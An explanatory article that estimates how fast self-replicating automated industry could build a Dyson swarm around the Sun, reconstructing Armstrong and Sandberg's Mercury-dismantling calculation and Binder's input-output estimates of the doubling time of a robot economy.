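# How fast self-replicating industry could capture the solar system's energy

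## What does it mean to capture the Sun's energy, and why does doubling time decide the date?

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical set of solar collectors around the Sun, numerous enough to catch much of its light. Nobody could build one today. How soon anyone could depends on self-replicating industry, meaning machines, factories and power plants that can together copy all their own parts without human labour. Such an industry could grow roughly as bacteria do in a dish, with each generation producing the next, until it ran short of sunlight or matter. Several authors have calculated how long that growth would take to surround the Sun with collectors, and their answers range from a few years to many centuries.

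### How much power there is to capture

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of this, or one part in two billion. Nearly all the rest leaves the solar system without hitting anything.

Human industry uses far less power than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). That is an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts, so the Sun's output is about 19 trillion times humanity's. At its present rate, the world would take some 600,000 years to use the energy the Sun gives off in one second.

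Capturing this power means placing collectors in the sunlight to turn part of it into electricity or another useful form. Whether the collectors run computers, furnaces or habitats, the energy ends up as heat, which the equipment must radiate into space to avoid getting ever hotter. A complete swarm in steady operation would therefore give off about as much power as the Sun does, mostly as infrared instead of visible light. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), by the astronomer Jason Wright, assumes little about the purpose of such a structure beyond that it uses a great deal of energy to do some kind of task. Wright estimates that humanity had by then put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, enough to block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

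The usual measure for power on this scale comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 sorted hypothetical civilisations by how much energy they consume. *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, reproduces his original wording. Type I was a civilisation close to the Earth's level at the time, about 4 × 10^12 watts. Popular accounts often redefine it as one that uses all the sunlight reaching its planet, which for the Earth is some 40,000 times more. Type II can harness the energy its own star radiates, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Kardashev's example was a civilisation that had built a Dyson sphere. Type III can use the energy of a whole galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts. Carl Sagan later added decimals between the types, setting 1.0 at 10^16 watts and adding 0.1 for every tenfold increase in power. Humanity is now at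 about 0.73 on his scale.

Centauri Dreams points out that the definition of Type II leaves some room for argument over whether a civilisation must harness its star or only use a comparable amount of power from any source. The two readings are equivalent for a Dyson swarm, because its power comes from the star.

### Dyson's proposal of 1960

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) pictured stars wrapped in a gauze of light-traps. The physicist Freeman Dyson took the idea from the novel and quantified it in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial life. He reasoned that any civilisation astronomers could observe would very probably be millions of years old, and would by then have expanded to the limits of its supply of matter and energy. To estimate those limits, he used the solar system as a model, with Jupiter as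 the source of matter and the Sun as the source of energy.

An industry that grows by 1 percent a year grows by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. Dismantling Jupiter and rearranging it would take about 10^37 joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere with twice the radius of the Earth's orbit, Jupiter's mass would form a layer two or three metres thick, with 200 grams on every square centimetre. Dyson thought that people could live comfortably in such a layer and that it could hold all the machinery for using the sunlight falling on it. He therefore expected an intelligent species to occupy an "artificial biosphere" around its star within a few thousand years of becoming industrial. From a distance, this would be a dark object about as large as the Earth's orbit, glowing in the infrared at around 10 microns.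 He proposed that astronomers look for such objects.

The 1 percent is an assumption about behaviour, and changing it changes the date. The 800 years is harder to change, because dismantling Jupiter would take all the Sun's output for that long, however quickly factories copied themselves, unless the civilisation had another source of energy. But Dyson needed a planet that large only because he wanted metres of material to live in. Collectors that only catch light can be far thinner, so a small planet may be enough for a swarm of them. In the best-known later estimate, by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years. Thinness matters because, by Wright's estimate, even a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly an Earth's mass of material.

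In the June paper, Dyson wrote of a "spherical shell", which some readers took to be solid. Replying to letters in July, he called a single rigid shell or ring "mechanically impossible" and said he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects", each on its own orbit. Wright's earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) describes this reply.

The Sun's gravity would pull every part of a stationary shell inward, and a steel shell at the Earth's distance would have to bear hundreds of times the stress that the strongest steels can take. Nothing would hold the shell in place either, because the Sun exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it. A small push would set it drifting until one side hit the Sun. Jack Smith, in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), adds that comets and asteroids could break it. Separate objects on separate orbits avoid most of these problems, although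 a very large number of them would have to avoid colliding with one another.

Another advantage of the swarm is that it works before it is finished, which speeds its growth. The first collector supplies power as soon as it is in place, and its owners can use some of that power to make the next. Smith describes this as a positive feedback loop. Because of this loop, a swarm should grow exponentially, with the amount added each year proportional to the amount already there.

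### Why a whole industry has to copy itself

The factories that make the collectors have to multiply too. If their number stayed fixed, they would soon have more power than they could use, and the swarm would grow by the same amount each year.

The theory of self-replicating machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on it in 1948. He described how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. This may seem impossible, because the builder has to contain both the plan of its product and the means of carrying out the plan, which suggests that each generation would be simpler than the one before. Von Neumann's design has a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which runs the other two in turn. If the description covers these three parts, the constructor builds a second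 set of them. The copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the controller places the duplicate in the new machine, which can do everything the original could. The machine uses one description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy, much as living cells use their DNA.

Von Neumann's argument settles the logic of self-reproduction but leaves out most of the work, because he supposed that his machine sat among ready-made parts and only had to find and assemble them. A real robot that assembles other robots needs a supply of motors, bearings, wire, chips and batteries. Making those parts takes mines, refineries, chemical plants, machine tools and chip factories, as well as power plants to run them, and all of these wear out and need copying too. The whole set has to replicate, so it is a little misleading to picture a single robot that lands on a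 planet and copies itself. The set need not make everything at one site, but any part it cannot make has to come from outside, and that outside supply must double as often as everything else does.

The world economy already makes all its own parts, so in one sense it replicates itself. But it needs people at nearly every step, and the number of people does not double even in a decade. In a self-replicating industry, robots and software would do all of that work. Energy, materials and construction time would still limit its growth, but the size of the human workforce would not.

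A convenient measure of how fast the industry grows is its doubling time, the time it takes for the whole stock of machines, or its power supply, to double. This can be much longer than the time one machine takes to make another. Suppose a robot arm can assemble a second arm in a day, but a new chip factory takes two years to build. After the first few rounds the chips run out, and the number of arms then grows no faster than chip production does. The doubling time also depends on how much of its output the industry puts back into growth. If equipment makes its own weight in new equipment every year, and each new piece immediately starts making more, the stock doubles in about eight months. If half the output goes to other purposes, doubling takes nearly seventeen months.

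### Forty-four doublings

With a doubling time in hand, the date follows from very little arithmetic. The Sun's output is about 1.9 × 10^13 times the power humanity uses now. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and forty by about a trillion. To multiply it by 1.9 × 10^13 takes

log₂(1.9 × 10^13) ≈ 44 doublings,

so the time needed is 44 times the doubling time. For steady growth at a rate g per year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 70 years when g is 1 percent.

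| Growth of power supply | Doubling time | Time to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year (Dyson's assumption) | 70 years | about 3,100 years |
| 2 percent a year | 35 years | about 1,500 years |
| 2.4 percent a year (world average, past 75 years) | 29 years | about 1,300 years |
| 30 percent a year (solar power in 2025) | 2.6 years | about 120 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 44 years |
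| Doubling every month | 1 month | under 4 years |

In a similar projection in 1964, Kardashev also assumed 1 percent annual growth and put Type II about 3,200 years away. Actual growth has been somewhat faster. The Energy Institute reports that global energy demand has risen sixfold in 75 years, which works out to 2.4 percent a year, although supply grew only 1.7 percent in 2025. Solar generation grew 30 percent that year. A young industry that supplies 8.7 percent of the world's electricity can sustain that rate more easily than a whole economy, so the table's row for that rate is an illustration, not a forecast.

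This growth could not stay on Earth for long. Thirteen doublings would raise human power use to equal all the sunlight that strikes the planet, and the waste heat would make the surface unlivable well before then. At least the remaining thirty-one doublings would have to happen in space.

The figure of 44 doublings is fairly robust because it depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between the two powers. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as waste heat, and counting only the useful third triples the ratio but adds fewer than two doublings. Capturing only a tenth of the Sun's output would take a little over three fewer doublings. Ignoring all the industry on Earth and starting from the 0.1 square kilometres of panels in orbit would raise the count only to about 63, which would add nineteen months for an industry that doubles every month. An error in the doubling time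 matters far more because it multiplies the total time. An industry that doubles every year instead of every month takes twelve times as long.

All of this assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and a slowdown near the end could greatly delay completion. Each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so nearly all the building happens in the last few doublings. Ten doublings before completion, the swarm captures only a thousandth of the Sun's light. Suppose an industry doubles every year until it captures 1 percent of the Sun's output, which takes between 37 and 38 years. Its construction rate then stops rising, perhaps because launchers can lift material off a planet only so fast, or because the equipment there cannot shed heat any faster. If the industry keeps adding collectors at the yearly rate it has already reached, capturing the other 99 percent takes about 140 more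 years. It finishes more than a century late, even though it kept to schedule for 37 of the 44 doublings.

People who disagree about the date therefore mostly disagree about how short the doubling time can become, and whether it can stay that short while the industry goes from capturing the first percent of the Sun's light to the last. Starting from today's level of power use, an industry would have to double about once a month for nearly the whole process to finish within a few years. At the growth rates of the past 75 years, it would take more than a thousand years.

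## What does the best-known estimate, 31 years to dismantle Mercury, calculate?

The 31-year figure comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). They imagine an automated mine on Mercury that throws rock into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to the mine, which can then throw more rock. They calculate that this cycle would use up the whole planet in 31 years and 85 days.

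Their work is still a common starting point. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) draws on it and on the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the basic case that self-copying probes could settle other galaxies using little energy. It then examines what the probes would do when they arrived.

### An estimate made for another purpose

Armstrong and Sandberg made the estimate for a paper on the Fermi paradox, not to predict when the solar system would be industrialised. The paradox is that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen many times among some 5 × 10^22 visible stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. They argued that the puzzle is harder than most people had assumed, because a civilisation able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies, and civilisations in millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach us. A SciTechDaily article that cites the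 paper quotes the view that this makes the Fermi question tougher "by a factor of billions". Sending a self-copying probe to every galaxy within reach would take a great deal of energy by present standards, which they proposed to supply with a Dyson swarm. Six hours of the Sun's output would be enough even for the most demanding of their small probes, hence the paper's title, "Eternity in six hours".

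How long the swarm takes to build hardly matters for this argument, because aliens have had billions of years, and both 31 years and 3,000 years are negligible by comparison. The paper could therefore use rough inputs, chosen to be cautious. Sandberg later wrote on his blog, in *Likely not even a microDyson*, that "we did not try to push things". The building time matters a little more to one part of the paper. If aliens are absent because civilisations destroy themselves, they must do so before they launch any probes, and a building time of a few decades leaves less time for that than a longer one would.

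The paper credits the idea of taking a planet apart with power from its own material to an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who had written a program to simulate it in the 1990s. In his talk *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) said he had used Bradbury's numbers, especially those for Mercury.

The calculation is in section 4 of a preprint dated 12 March 2013. *Acta Astronautica* published the paper on 10 April, but one reader who compared the two versions reported that the journal text cuts the eight pages on the launch phase to a single paragraph. The published abstract is consistent with that report but does not prove it. Armstrong and Sandberg added a sentence there on how building Dyson spheres becomes feasible given "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation". They name deceleration and collisions as examples of what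 they analyse at length, and do not mention dismantling planets. If the reader is right, the 31-year estimate appears only in the preprint, and the paper's publication in a journal adds little support for it.

### The inputs and the result

The calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, the seed from which everything else grows. Sunlight at Mercury's average distance from the Sun delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, more than six times as much as at Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this reaches the mine as useful power, after losses in concentrating, converting and beaming it.

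A tenth of the useful power goes to launching material, possibly with mass drivers, which are electromagnetic tracks that throw material off a planet without rockets. Throwing one kilogram fast enough to escape Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. The other nine-tenths of the power, or 81 megajoules for every kilogram launched, goes to breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, or is lost. This allowance is fairly generous, about thirty times what Sandberg later allowed for heating and melting silicon, although making finished equipment would take more energy than melting.

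"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors. Spreading half of the planet's 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms evenly over a sphere the size of its orbit, which has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres, gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre. The paper uses this result as the collectors' areal density (mass per square metre) and does not derive the figure from a collector design. In iron, it would make a sheet half a millimetre thick, which the paper calls "ample" for what would mostly be mirrors. The paper suggests that a real collector would more likely be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts, so it could be much lighter.

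The last input is a five-year lag between launching material and having it operate as a collector in the right orbit. This is far longer than the 88 days Mercury takes to orbit the Sun.

With these inputs, power at first rises in five-year steps. Armstrong explained in his talk that nothing happens for the first five years, because the material is still on its way. Power then jumps when the first generation of collectors starts work, and jumps again when the generation built with that power arrives. The steps gradually smooth out into steady exponential growth. Most of the planet's mass is removed in the last four of the 31 years.

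The 31 years start when the seed begins running, so they exclude the time needed to develop the machines. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that people will eventually be able to automate any task they can perform, and treats self-replicating machines and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia". Armstrong guessed that the world could put the seed in place in about 15 years if everyone wanted to. He also thought that 31 years was unrealistically slow, and that a civilisation capable of such a project would finish it in 15 years or less, probably using large asteroids instead of Mercury.

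The seed may be a bigger undertaking than it sounds. One square kilometre of panels with these efficiencies would power the launch of about a million tonnes a year, and the mine and launchers would have to handle that much from the first day. Armstrong and Sandberg, however, describe their scheme as an automated version of the small mining operation that they think a major government could set up on Mercury even today, at great expense.

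The authors care most that the feedback loop between power and mining closes. If it does, they write, the details are "not all that important". In another blog post, *What is the natural timescale for making a Dyson shell?*, Sandberg calculated how long a shell would take without this loop. A million solar-cell factories of the size common when he wrote, each producing at a constant rate, would need 140 billion years to make a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

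An early objection was that dismantling Mercury would take too much energy. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reported a Forbes writer's calculation that recovering the energy spent would take 174 years. That figure is hard to reconcile with the output of a complete swarm. Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the least energy that could pull it completely apart, is 1.8 × 10^30 joules. A full swarm that is one-third efficient supplies about 1.3 × 10^26 watts, so it would produce this energy in about four hours, or in under two days if only a tenth of the power went to launching. Recovery would take 174 years only if the collectors supplied less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

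### Rebuilding the model

Armstrong and Sandberg give their inputs and result but no equation. The equation below is a reconstruction, and their program may have worked differently.

The first step is to find how much new collector one square metre of working collector can launch in a year. It has about 300 watts available for launching, and there are 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year:

(9,026 W × 1/3 × 1/10 × 3.16 × 10^7 s) ÷ (9 × 10^6 J/kg) ≈ 1,055 kg a year

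Half of that is usable, and each square metre of collector needs 3.92 kilograms:

1,055 × 1/2 ÷ 3.92 ≈ 135 square metres a year

Each square metre of collector therefore supplies enough energy to launch the material for another one every 2.7 days. This is the collector's energy payback time, the time it must run to produce the energy that went into making it.

Now let A(t) be the area at work after t years. Material launched today starts work in five years, so the area arriving today depends on how much was at work five years ago:

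dA/dt = 135 A(t − 5)

Once the early steps have smoothed out, the area grows as e^(rt). Putting that into the equation gives

r · e^(5r) = 135,

and r comes out at about 0.98 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about eight and a half months.

Starting from one square kilometre, the equation gives the following schedule.

| Years since the start | Collectors at work (km²) | Power supplied (watts) |
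|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 676 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 15 | 229,000 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 20 | 5.2 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| 25 | 9.1 × 10^9 | 2.7 × 10^19 |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 35 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 40.7 | 4.2 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

After ten years, the swarm supplies about a tenth as much power as humanity uses now. After twenty, it supplies about as much as the sunlight that strikes the Earth. The last of Mercury's material leaves after 35.7 years, and 98 percent of the planet leaves in the final four years, much as in the paper.

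Capturing the Sun's output takes somewhat longer than dismantling Mercury. When the planet is gone, less than 1 percent of the swarm is working. The rest is still in the factories or on its way into position, and the last of it starts work after 40.7 years. Adding the same five-year delay to the paper's result would put the complete swarm at about 36 years. Sandberg later recalled the estimate as about 40 years, without saying why it differs from 31.

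Dismantling Mercury takes about four and a half years longer in the reconstruction than in the paper, and the preprint does not contain enough detail to explain the gap. The paper may have counted only the energy needed to lift the usable half of the material. Each square metre would then launch 269 square metres a year instead of 135, and launching would end after 31.5 years, very close to the paper's figure. But the paper says that Mercury will be "completely disassembled", which suggests that all the material is launched. The paper could also have let the launch energy fall as the planet shrank and its gravity weakened, but this would save only about half a year, because the effect is small until near the end.

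### Why the five years is not a doubling time

The paper's five years cannot be the doubling time, although people who cite the paper sometimes read it that way and scale the 31 years up or down in proportion. Growing from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10^16 takes about 55 doublings, which would take 276 years at five years each. In 31 years, one square kilometre would grow to only about 76.

The doubling time is much shorter than the lag because a collector keeps launching material during the lag. By the time the first new square metre starts work, material for about 675 square metres is on its way. In steady growth, the swarm becomes about 137 times larger during each five-year lag, which is roughly seven doublings.

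For any lag L, the growth equation can be written as

r = ln(135 / r) / L.

The 135, which combines efficiency, launch energy and the weight of collectors, is inside a logarithm, and the whole expression is divided by the lag. A large change in launch energy therefore has only a modest effect on the growth rate, while a change in the lag has a large one. The table shows the reconstruction's results when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

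| Case | Doubling time | Mercury gone after | All collectors at work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's inputs | 8.5 months | 35.7 years | 40.7 years |
| Launching ten times less efficient | 13.5 months | 59 years | 64 years |
| Launching ten times more efficient | 6 months | 24 years | 29 years |
| Lag of one year | 2.3 months | 10 years | 11 years |
| Lag of six months | 6 weeks | 5.9 years | 6.4 years |
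| No lag | 2 days | 104 days | 104 days |

Launching ten times more efficiently shortens the doubling time only from about eight months to six. (Taken literally, a tenfold gain is a stretch, because launching already gets a tenth of the power, so nothing would be left for processing. Needing less energy overall would have the same effect on growth, as would making the collectors ten times lighter, although most of Mercury could then be left in place.) Cutting the lag to one year would complete the swarm in 11 years instead of about 41, and cutting it to six months would complete it in a little over 6, if nothing else causes delays. The size of the seed matters less, since starting with a hundredth of a square kilometre would delay everything by less than five years.

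Shortening the lag reduces the total time by a somewhat smaller factor. If the lag is ten times shorter, the swarm is finished only about six times sooner, because each generation has less time to launch its successors and the work takes more generations. The work lasts about eight lags when the lag is five years and about thirteen when it is six months. Scaling the paper's 31 years in proportion to the lag would give three years for a six-month lag, about half of what the equation gives.

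The bottom row keeps the same heavy collectors and inefficient launchers but removes the lag, and dismantling Mercury then takes 104 days. Nearly all of the 31 years is therefore spent waiting for material to become collectors.

This also explains most of the gap between the 31 years and some much shorter estimates. In the mailing-list thread *SPACE*, Leitl (1999) quotes Bradbury as saying that dismantling Mercury and harvesting the Sun's entire output would take about 11 days, with collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre. Sandberg later worked through a similar case, assuming that each square metre of collector gathers about 300 watts and that making another takes about 40 megajoules, mostly to lift material out of Earth's gravity, which is much stronger than Mercury's. If new collectors start work at once, their total area grows 2.7-fold every 37 hours, and they surround the Sun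 in 78 days. He attributed the paper's longer estimate to its "pretty slow transport system".

Bradbury had also seen that transport matters. When Leitl called 11 days "awfully swift", Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, replied that this would take machines that double in number as fast as nanotechnology might allow. He said the speed was constrained by how thin the collectors can be and how long it takes to move them to the far side of the Sun. Two days later, in *Planetary Dismantlement* (1999), he added that these two constraints had the greatest effect in his simulations, although he accepted that waste heat was also a significant concern.

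The lag cannot be zero, because collectors need time to spread out around the Sun. Sandberg gives about a year as the natural time for moving something the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Mercury's orbit is smaller, so its 88-day period is probably a better guide to how long collectors would take to spread around it. If so, a six-month lag leaves about three months to refine the material and make the collectors.

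### The factories inside the lag

The reconstructed equation counts only collectors. It has no term for mines, refineries, launchers or the factories that make them, and the preprint's list of assumptions doesn't mention them either. Armstrong said in his talk that the project would build mining equipment and factories "as we go along". In effect, the model assumes that whenever a new collector starts supplying power, Mercury already has the equipment to use it.

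In the reconstruction, the launchers are removing about 11 trillion tonnes a second by the time the planet is used up, or about 150 kilograms a second for every square metre of its original surface. Launching alone would take about 10^23 watts, and ten times that much power would be arriving at the planet. thequantummilkman argues in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the surface would become too hot for the launchers well before then, which could extend the work by decades to millennia.

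The material used for equipment would not change the estimate much. If half of the usable material became machinery instead of collectors, dismantling Mercury would take only four or five years longer. The time needed to build the equipment could change the estimate far more. If a refinery takes three years to build, and construction cannot begin until its power is available, that power goes unused for three years and the effective lag is eight years instead of five. The builders could avoid this by starting early, but they would then need enough construction machinery to work three years ahead of demand, and the stock of that machinery would have to grow as fast as everything else.

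At that rate, every kind of equipment in the loop has to double about every eight and a half months for more than thirty years. Armstrong and Sandberg derived the rate from a payback time of a few days and a five-year lag that they chose because it seemed cautious, not from how long it takes to build a mine, a refinery or a chip factory. Whether five years is cautious depends on how quickly an automated industry can reproduce its own equipment.

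## How fast could a fully automated industry double with today's production methods?

On Earth, a fully automated industry using today's machines could probably double about once a year. Damon Binder, of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, derives this figure from US government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost.) His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the full calculation. He assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

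### What the tables record

The calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and Binder uses 398 of them. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry holds, and how fast they wear out. The entries are in dollars, but Binder argues they are detailed enough to closely track the underlying tonnes and kilowatt-hours.

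The same industries grow far more slowly today. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If robots removed the shortage of workers, nearly all output could go into growth.

### Finding the fastest growth rate

Von Neumann, who described the self-copying machine, also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. An example with invented numbers and only two industries, machinery and construction, shows the method.

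The machinery industry needs 50 cents of machinery and 50 cents of buildings to make $1 of machinery a year. The construction industry needs $1 of machinery and no buildings to make $1 of buildings a year. Each industry also uses up 20 cents of its own product for every dollar it makes, and a tenth of all machinery and buildings wears out each year. Suppose the economy starts with $100 of machinery and $50 of buildings, which is just enough to make $100 of machinery and $50 of buildings a year.

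| | Machinery | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| In place at the start | $100 | $50 |
| Made each year | $100 | $50 |
| Used up in production | $20 | $10 |
| Replaces what wears out | $10 | $5 |
| Left over for growth | $70 | $35 |

Both stocks grow at a rate of 70 percent a year, so the economy keeps its two-to-one mix and can keep growing at that rate. If new equipment starts work at once, growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or about 0.99 years. With any other mix, some machinery or buildings would sit idle until the economy built enough of whichever was in short supply.

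For hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping takes the form

x = A x + D x + g K x.

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the goods used up in production, D the goods that replace worn-out capital, and K the capital each industry must hold. The growth rate g and the mix x are both unknown. Rearranging gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹ K x = (1/g) x,

where I is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvalue problem: the matrix on the left has to multiply every entry of x by the same number, the eigenvalue, which is 1/g. In the toy economy it is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A standard theorem guarantees that only one mix of positive outputs satisfies the equation, and the g that goes with it is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate.

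### Replacing the workers

Binder adds two industries to the tables, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every other industry then has to own enough robots to replace its manual workers and buy enough computing to replace all its workers.

In his central case, a humanoid robot costs $30,000. By working around the clock, it replaces about four full-time employees who cost $70,000 a year each, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages takes about 10 cents' worth of robot. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers, which adds another 5 cents. The $30,000 is a guess at the price in mass production, and full-size humanoids now cost far more. The computing figure is much less certain because it relies on a 2020 estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, whose plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand.

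The doubling time is not very sensitive to the cost of robots or the amount of computing needed to replace a worker. With plants running around the clock, Binder's economy doubles in 10 months if labour is free and in 11 months if it has to make its own robots and chips. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, doubling takes 18 months. This is because most of the capital is in machinery, buildings, metals and power plants, which the economy needs whether people or robots do the work.

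### About a year, with everything reinvested

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds an assumption to the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock, stopping for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Industry makes its own robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
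| Mining and energy need more capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New buildings and equipment take time to start work | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. If so, it would double every 9 to 14 months, with delays included and all output reinvested. Even on Earth, doubling with today's methods would take slightly longer than the eight and a half months that the Mercury estimate needs, so Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year lag is less cautious than it looks.

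The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time because builders do not need all the materials on the first day.

It may seem odd that delays matter so little here, when they account for nearly all of the 31 years on Mercury. Binder's one-industry version of his model, in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, leads to the same equation as the Mercury reconstruction:

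r · e^(rL) = a,

where L is the lag and a is how much new equipment each unit of equipment can make in a year. On Mercury, a was 135. In Binder's economy, it is only about 0.8. Equipment takes more than a year to make its own value in new equipment, and waiting another six months only stretches the doubling time from about 11 months to 14.

Binder's article gives rounder figures. The economy would double about once a year, or in "well under two years" with construction delays, and in 20 months if it reinvested half its output. The 20-month figure probably leaves out the delays, since it is roughly twice the 11 months for full reinvestment without them. The share reinvested may be higher than half, because Binder argues that companies and countries that consumed more would soon fall behind those that consumed less.

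The tables for other rich countries give similar results. Across 16 of these countries, excluding Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data, the doubling time with free labour and today's working hours averages 1.3 years. It is 1.8 years in Germany and 1.0 in France. These tables are coarser, with 45 industries, and give 1.3 years for the United States instead of 1.1.

### Fuel and ore

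Growth at this pace would use up cheap oil within a few doublings. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and Binder estimates that expanding the economy fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Replacing fossil fuels with today's solar panels and batteries would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. The batteries cause most of the slowdown. In Binder's round-the-clock case, excluding construction delays, an economy running on solar panels at 2023 costs doubles in 14 months. Adding four hours of battery storage raises that to 22 months, and four hours is not enough to get through a night. Collectors orbiting the Sun would be in constant light and need little storage, so the slower figure matters mainly while industry is still on Earth.

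Metals are a smaller problem at first. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow overall growth. Copper is probably the tightest of the bulk metals. Miners now dig ore with about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent, which would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and it makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust.

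Gold and silver, which electronics depend on, may be harder to replace. One reader of Binder's posts estimated that extracting them from ordinary rock at the current rate of world production would cost more than the entire economy. In Binder's model, making the mines for iron, gold, silver and some other ores twenty times as capital-intensive lengthens the doubling time only from 11 months to 13. But once ores run out, the remaining scarce metals are bound up in common minerals, and extracting them could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Electronics makers would have to find ways to use less of these metals before then.

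Binder works out these mineral costs only for an economy up to ten times larger, a little over three doublings. The results are somewhat reassuring about the start of an industrial explosion, but they don't cover the rest of the 44 doublings that a swarm requires.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. Machinery is 1.1 percent of US output but would be 17 percent of the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from 4.7 percent to nearly 20 percent. The economy cannot reach the von Neumann rate until the mix changes.

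Binder models the change with a simplified set of 71 industries and a planner who decides how much of each industry's output to invest. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and about two years the second time. It grows slowly because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. Machinery starts from such a small base that it can double within months. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

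Much of the four years comes from construction delays. If plants ran around the clock and new capital started work immediately, electricity would double in 2.4 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output would not speed up the doubling, because the industries that make machinery and metals could not expand any faster.

Four years may be optimistic, because the planner never builds the wrong factory and real investors would need time to redirect their money. But companies will probably have built many robots and automated plants before AI can do every job, which would speed up the start. The slow start hardly matters for a Dyson swarm, because it happens only once and adds about four years compared with doubling every year from the beginning.

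### Two shorter calculations

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar arrived at about one year by simpler means in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. Their preferred method compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories. Citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, they give $2.6 trillion of manufacturing output in 2022 from $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests that factories could reproduce their own value in about two years. (The note prints both figures as billions. Trillions must be right, since Binder's data put the private buildings and equipment of the whole US economy at about $27 trillion. The note's summary table also has the division upside down.)

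Davidson and Hadshar treat these two years as the doubling time. This ignores continuous reinvestment, which would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months, and wear, which would lengthen it again to about 22 months if a tenth of the capital wore out each year. The two errors nearly cancel. They then shorten their estimate to a year or less, mainly because AI might run factories two to four times more productively. Binder's central calculation doesn't include such a gain.

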